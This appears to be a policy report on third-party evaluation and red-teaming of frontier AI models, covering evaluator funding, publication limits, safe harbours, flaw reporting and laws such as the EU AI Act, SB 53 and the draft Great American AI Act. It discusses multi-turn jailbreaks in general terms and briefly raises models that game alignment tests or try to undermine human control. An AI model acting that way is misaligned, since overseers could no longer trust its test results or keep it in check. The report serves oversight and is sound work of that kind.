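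For a firm of Accenture's size, the evaluation fee is unlikely to reach 10% of revenue, but a limit on fees would miss most of the conflict of interest. Suppose Accenture earned $500 million a year from helping clients use Claude, and a harsh report reduced that income by 5%. The firm would lose $25 million a year, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation.

Accenture also has a reason to look for faults, since its clients will blame it if a system it recommended fails. Anthropic expects the evaluations to draw on the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge could improve tests of products like the shop's assistant, but it may help less with harms to private users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

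Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic will fund the work directly but says that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither exists yet. It also says that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The UK's institute has evaluated models with public money for years, so the gap Anthropic describes is presumably in funding for permanent teams inside companies.

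An evaluator could meet Anthropic's condition of owning no shares in the company and still profit from Claude's success, and admitting this conflict wouldn't remove it. Anthropic could reduce the conflict without waiting for a government, for example by paying several years' funding in advance into a fund that another body controls. Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude-based services, and publish what it earns from each activity.

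### What testers may publish

Developers can limit what outsiders publish in several ways, and each has a legitimate purpose.

| Term | Developer's reason | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | It can share unreleased models and trade secrets | The tester may be unable to explain what limited the work |
| Advance review | It can catch factual errors and accidental leaks | It can delay or soften criticism |
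| Time to fix | Attackers don't learn of a weakness while it still works | Customers use a faulty product without warning |
| Redaction | It can remove dangerous instructions and commercial secrets | The missing evidence may be what the conclusion depends on |

In November 2025, OpenAI said that outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular had all published assessments after this review. Under the excerpted contract terms, any research use of a tester's work needed written approval and had to be non-commercial.

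The confidentiality rule for unreleased models covered any version that OpenAI hadn't released by the proposed publication date. If a tester found that an early version's safeguards failed after six turns, and OpenAI fixed the fault before launch, she would need permission to show how that version had failed because it would never be released. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years for information that wasn't a trade secret. By then, customers may no longer be using the version she tested.

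OpenAI's principles of September 2026 put more weight on the assessors' own judgement. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. One of the four assessment areas is whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks, including under realistic operating conditions. Developers would get time to fix the problems assessors find and could request redactions.

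A right to request a redaction is weaker than a right to approve the whole publication, so this looks like an improvement for assessors. The size of the improvement depends on who decides when an assessor refuses a request, and on how long the developer is allowed for a repair. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days before they publish a flaw. An assessor who waited that long to publish a flaw in an AI model could end up publishing after a newer version had replaced it. Having no deadline would be worse, because the developer could keep a finding private by never finishing the repair.

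The security argument for withholding results is strongest for the text of a working attack and much weaker for the number of goals tested, the failure rate per conversation, the turn at which failures occurred and the judge's error rate. A tester could publish those figures immediately and hold back the attack text until the developer repairs the fault or a fixed deadline passes.

Commercial secrecy is harder to weigh, because some commercial information also affects safety. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to avoid helping competitors, who could reduce Anthropic's profits but also increase the risk to the public if they moved faster. But the same reasoning could justify withholding almost any detail of how a company trains its models, so it needs a limit.

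The public has an interest in better testing methods as well as in checks on individual companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditors only to verify companies' claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on them. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticise the methods or develop better ones. This is a strong argument for publishing how a test worked, even when the developer has good reasons to withhold some of the results.

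Companies can also publish their responses to outside reviewers. When reviewers assessed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI reported which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others, so readers could see where the company and its reviewers disagreed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to outside testers without approval take a much greater risk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that they broke company policies on sensitive information and damaged "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

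The Wall Street Journal gave a more specific account, summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The newspaper's sources said that the three worked on safety and that OpenAI fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI's complaint is about procedure, and would apply equally whether the researchers shared a trade secret or evidence of a serious danger. The Journal's account raises the possibility that the researchers wanted outsiders to examine a safety problem, though sharing information with an outsider doesn't establish that motive. Judging whether the dismissals were fair would require knowing what the researchers shared, whether they had tried to raise it internally, and whether the recipient already had permission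 to receive similar information.

OpenAI has a reasonable interest in enforcing its rules, since a careless disclosure could expose an unfixed weakness. But the dismissals, which came nine days after it published its principles for outside assessors, may make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors even when they are allowed to. A list of approved contacts protects the company, but employees also need a clear way to report a concern when their managers don't want assessors to hear it.

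### Testing without an invitation

Researchers without a contract aren't bound by publication terms, but they must accept the product's ordinary terms of service. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms against "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can deter people from looking for flaws if companies interpret those terms broadly. A program that holds thousands of conversations might break such a rule even if every message is harmless.

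The most likely penalty for a researcher is an account ban. A company can suspend an account without going to court, and its monitoring software may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, because both send the same messages. A ban leaves the test incomplete, and the researcher may also lose an account she needs for other work. Researchers therefore have a reason to avoid the subjects most likely to trigger a ban, which are often the ones where a failure would do the most harm.

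Legal action is less likely but could be much more expensive. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who already have access don't break this law merely by using that access for an improper purpose. A researcher who sends hostile messages to a chatbot from her own account therefore has a reasonable defence. Her position is weaker if she opens new accounts after a ban, or if the chatbot gives her another customer's data and she keeps looking for more.

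Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot encouraging self-harm may not be one in the usual sense.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by having universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers and by letting researchers appeal bans.

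A tester needs both the legal promise, which protects her from a lawsuit over the results, and the technical one, which protects her from losing her account halfway through the test. The main difficulty is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Vetting helps, but it can exclude capable people who have no university or employer backing them.

The 2025 proposal, by 34 authors from fields including law, security and machine learning, covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Many companies provide only an email address for reports, and Longpre and Appel explain that researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom. Some report nothing, and others tell only one developer, even though the same flaw often exists in other companies' systems.

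Longpre and Appel recommend a standard AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates and, for harmful outputs, estimate how often they occur. For a multi-turn attack, the report would need to include the number of conversations, the turn limit and the judge. A developer that sends the successful message without the earlier conversation may get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone.

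Developers would also accept anonymous reports and pay bounties for a wider range of flaws. At the time of the proposal, companies that included AI systems in their bounties often limited them to security problems, such as a way into customers' accounts, so someone who found that a chatbot worsened delusions might not get paid.

A central Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company. This could save a lot of time when several products use the same model. But the center would also hold a collection of attacks that still work, which criminals would want to steal, so it would need strong security and permanent funding.

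By late 2026, developers had adopted some of these ideas, but mostly for people working under rules the companies had set. Anthropic's 2025 bounty on its classifiers went beyond ordinary security flaws by rewarding people who got past safeguards against harmful answers. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 gave selected assessors much deeper access but did not help uninvited researchers. There is much less public evidence that developers have promised uninvited testers protection from both lawsuits and bans, or that a coordination centre serves the whole industry. Before starting a long test, a researcher has to check whether a company's policy covers harmful conversations as well as security bugs, and whether it protects her from account bans as well as lawsuits.

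## What laws, agreements and standards require

None of the main published laws, agreements or standards on AI testing requires anyone to attack a model over several turns. Some call for outside testing, and the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, but a developer could often comply with single-prompt tests alone. The table covers nine of these documents and a draft US bill.

| Instrument | Is outside testing required? | Who qualifies? | What access is owed? | Must the test be adaptive or multi-turn? |
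|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the European Commission can order an evaluation | Experts the Commission appoints | The model and, if requested, its source code | It must be adversarial; no number of turns |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | People with expertise in the risk, testing experience and good security | "Appropriate" access and enough time | No; red-teaming is one of several methods |
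| California's SB 53 | No, but large developers must disclose their use of outsiders | Not defined | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; similar to California | Not defined | None | No |
| CAISI agreements | By voluntary agreement | US government evaluators | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | Not announced |
| June 2026 executive order | No; developers can volunteer | US government reviewers | Up to 30 days with a covered model | Unknown; the framework is unpublished |
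| White House Accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, not defined | Not specified | No |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year for large developers | Organisations with a federal licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Left to the verifier's plan and later rules |
| AEF-1 | No; voluntary standard | Evaluators who meet its conditions on independence | Minimum conditions for the work | No |
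| International network's best practice | No; voluntary guidance | Not defined | None | No; red-teaming is out of scope |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and must conduct and document adversarial testing, but can do all of this with its own staff.

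The Code of Practice goes further, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories promise that qualified, independent outsiders will evaluate their models alongside their own staff. The first of two exceptions applies if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference between the two, including in their safeguards, that would increase the risk.

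This exception could let through weaknesses that multi-turn tests find. Suppose a developer releases an update that is no more capable than the old model but whose safeguards fail more easily after eight turns. Capability benchmarks won't reveal the change. If the developer has tested the update only with single prompts, it may know of no relevant difference, so no external tester has to look for one.

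The second exception applies if the developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable when expertise is scarce, but a developer that offers poor terms is also more likely to find nobody.

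The Code also contains a limited safe harbour. After releasing a model, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their findings. The evaluators must follow rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases. These terms address several of the worries about lawsuits, account bans and endless delays. However, companies select the evaluators using criteria they publish, so a researcher who starts testing without applying can't count on the same protection.

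The Code might require multi-turn testing indirectly. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the Code's third appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results should also hold in real use. A developer would have trouble meeting this requirement if it relied on single prompts to show that its safeguards will withstand persistent users. Regulators could make that argument without changing the Code.

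The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, for example when a developer's documents don't show whether it has complied. A developer can't refuse these experts the way it can end a voluntary arrangement.

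### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using outside evaluators. When they release a model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently meet this requirement by saying so.

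The disclosure doesn't have to include the number of attempts, the turn limit or the judge's error rate. "External experts red-teamed the model" could therefore describe 500 single prompts or 500 hours of conversation. The law leaves out harm to distressed users because it concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who gives confidential evidence to one, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers allegedly did, can't assume that this part of the law applies.

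New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes the same approach to outside testing but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Testing by the US government

The federal government has tested many models by agreement with their developers. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

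CAISI can test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of publication, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and testers from several agencies can work in classified settings. CAISI gets better access than most outsiders, and a private evaluator couldn't easily replace the classified expertise.

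The agreements give the public weaker evidence. NIST's announcement includes no minimum amount of testing, no methods and no commitment to publish results. The focus is on national security, where testers usually ask first what a model can do, rather than how many turns a person would need to get past the released product's safeguards.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route for government access to models before release. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its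 planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

Thirty calendar days is about 21 business days, close to the 20 considered adequate for most evaluations under the EU Code. But 30 days is the maximum under the order, so a developer can offer a week and still meet its terms. The threshold also leaves out many models that need conversational testing, such as a companion chatbot that encourages delusions but can't write an exploit.

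The administration presented the framework to leading developers in early August but chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from press reports and people familiar with the process. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and the government will hold them in secure environments with detailed access logs. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, although Washington is particularly worried about those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

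Results from testing a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the version people will use. But testing this late leaves the developer less time to fix faults and misses accidents that happen earlier in development.

In September, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and procedures. They also feared that rules shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

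It makes sense to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. That reason doesn't justify withholding whether reviewers attack the safeguards, how long they spend doing it or who decides what happens after a bad result. Without those details, a buyer who hears that the government reviewed a model can't tell whether the review included any conversations with it.

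### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
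2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers divide the work sensibly. If the second team overlooks a faulty monitor, the outsider in the third layer may find it, and the board committee can hear about it without relying on the managers responsible. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

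The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that they also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

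The companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any criteria to audit against, and those criteria will be the companies' own internal standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees could therefore meet on time in January without any external findings to discuss.

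Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise but face very different amounts of scrutiny. One might spend about $46,000 on a single model, as estimated earlier, to pay for experts, thousands of long conversations and a check of the judge. Another might hire the firm that designed its controls, ask it to send 500 stored prompts and call the result an independent assessment.

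Desai has a commercial interest, so her remedies deserve more caution than her description of the gap, which anyone can check against the accord's text. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before work starts, published methods and an independent review of the assessors' quality. Minimum qualifications might exclude a small group of skilled attackers with no formal credentials, but the other measures would help readers judge whatever group the developer chose.

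The accord also doesn't specify what access auditors must have. The embedded agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI contain detailed access terms, but the companies and their evaluators set those. Under the accord, another signatory could give its auditor only a folder of documents and an interface with strict usage limits.

The task force may add some detail. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These warnings could provide useful evidence about attacks in real use if they include whole conversations. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its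 first official meeting.

### The draft Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the U.S. House, would legally require frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million to retain an "independent verification organization". Developers would have to begin the first engagement within a year of the law's passage and undergo a new audit and assessment every six months.

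The draft covers most of what the accord leaves open. An organisation would need a licence from the director of CAISI, who would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate. It would also have to disclose its funding sources and follow conflict-of-interest rules. The director would have to revoke the licence if the organisation lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection.

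The developer would have to give the verifier, on request, unredacted records, access to systems and staff, and anything else reasonably necessary. It could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, which makes this right of access much stronger than one the developer can withdraw.

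That penalty would take a much larger share of revenue from smaller developers. A company that refused to cooperate for a year could owe $365 million. That is 73% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.7% for one that earns $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $1.5 billion.

Under the draft, the developer would still hire its own verifier, presumably for a fee, so the verifier would still hope for future contracts. A verifier also could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless an injured person or a victim's representative could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since the draft's definition of a catastrophe includes damage above $1 billion. But with this much protection, the main penalty for carelessness would be the possible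 loss of the verifier's licence.

Verifiers would send their reports to the director, and the public would see little of them because the draft exempts them from freedom of information requests. State attorneys general could ask to receive them. Confidentiality might encourage developers to be more open with verifiers, but a shop choosing a model for its assistant couldn't compare two developers' audits. METR's current terms with Anthropic give it a right to publish, which the draft wouldn't guarantee to verifiers.

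The draft also doesn't say how to test. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the director would set minimum requirements. The rigor of testing would therefore depend on the director, who could require adaptive attacks over many turns or approve a plan made up of document reviews and standard benchmarks. The director could also update the requirements faster than Congress could amend a statute. The standard for safeguards is unusual because it depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on how often a model fails under attack but disagree on whether it meets that standard.

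The arrangement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If the first audit came at the one-year deadline and the others followed every six months, there would be time for about four audits. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the draft would also temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The proposal is unlikely to become law in its present form soon. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so someone would have to reintroduce it. Trahan's party, the Democrats, will control the agenda after winning both houses in the November midterms, but a new bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. By August, Trahan had already moved on to another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Nolan describes as placing oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework.

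### Standards for outside evaluators

Evaluators have started writing their own rules while they wait for governments to do so. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. A small organisation can cite it when a developer offers poor terms, and readers can use it to compare the conditions of different projects, such as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

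AEF-1 applies only if an evaluator and a developer agree to use it, and critics have found gaps in its check for conflicts of interest. Like Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, AEF-1 doesn't show whether an evaluator used a capable attacker. A test with one prompt per goal could meet every AEF-1 condition and still miss a weakness that appears only on the sixth turn.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published its best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026. The document covers only automated evaluations that others have already built, mostly evaluations of capabilities. It explicitly excludes red-teaming, even simple automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The network chose this scope because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first.

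Some of its advice is still useful for testing conversations. It recommends that a test of a customer-facing product imitate how customers use it, which for the shop's assistant would mean several turns. It also advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to record each change they make to their prompts, why they made it and how it affected the results. Readers could then see how much effort a red team had made and what it had learned.

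The document also warns that automation can push evaluators towards what a machine can easily score. A program can recognise a refusal much more reliably than growing emotional dependence over 300 messages, so a field that automates first may end up with good standards for detecting refusals but none for detecting dependence. The network refers evaluators to other organisations' guidance on agents and on studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It suggests no guidance for red-teaming, although it says that future publications may cover the subject.
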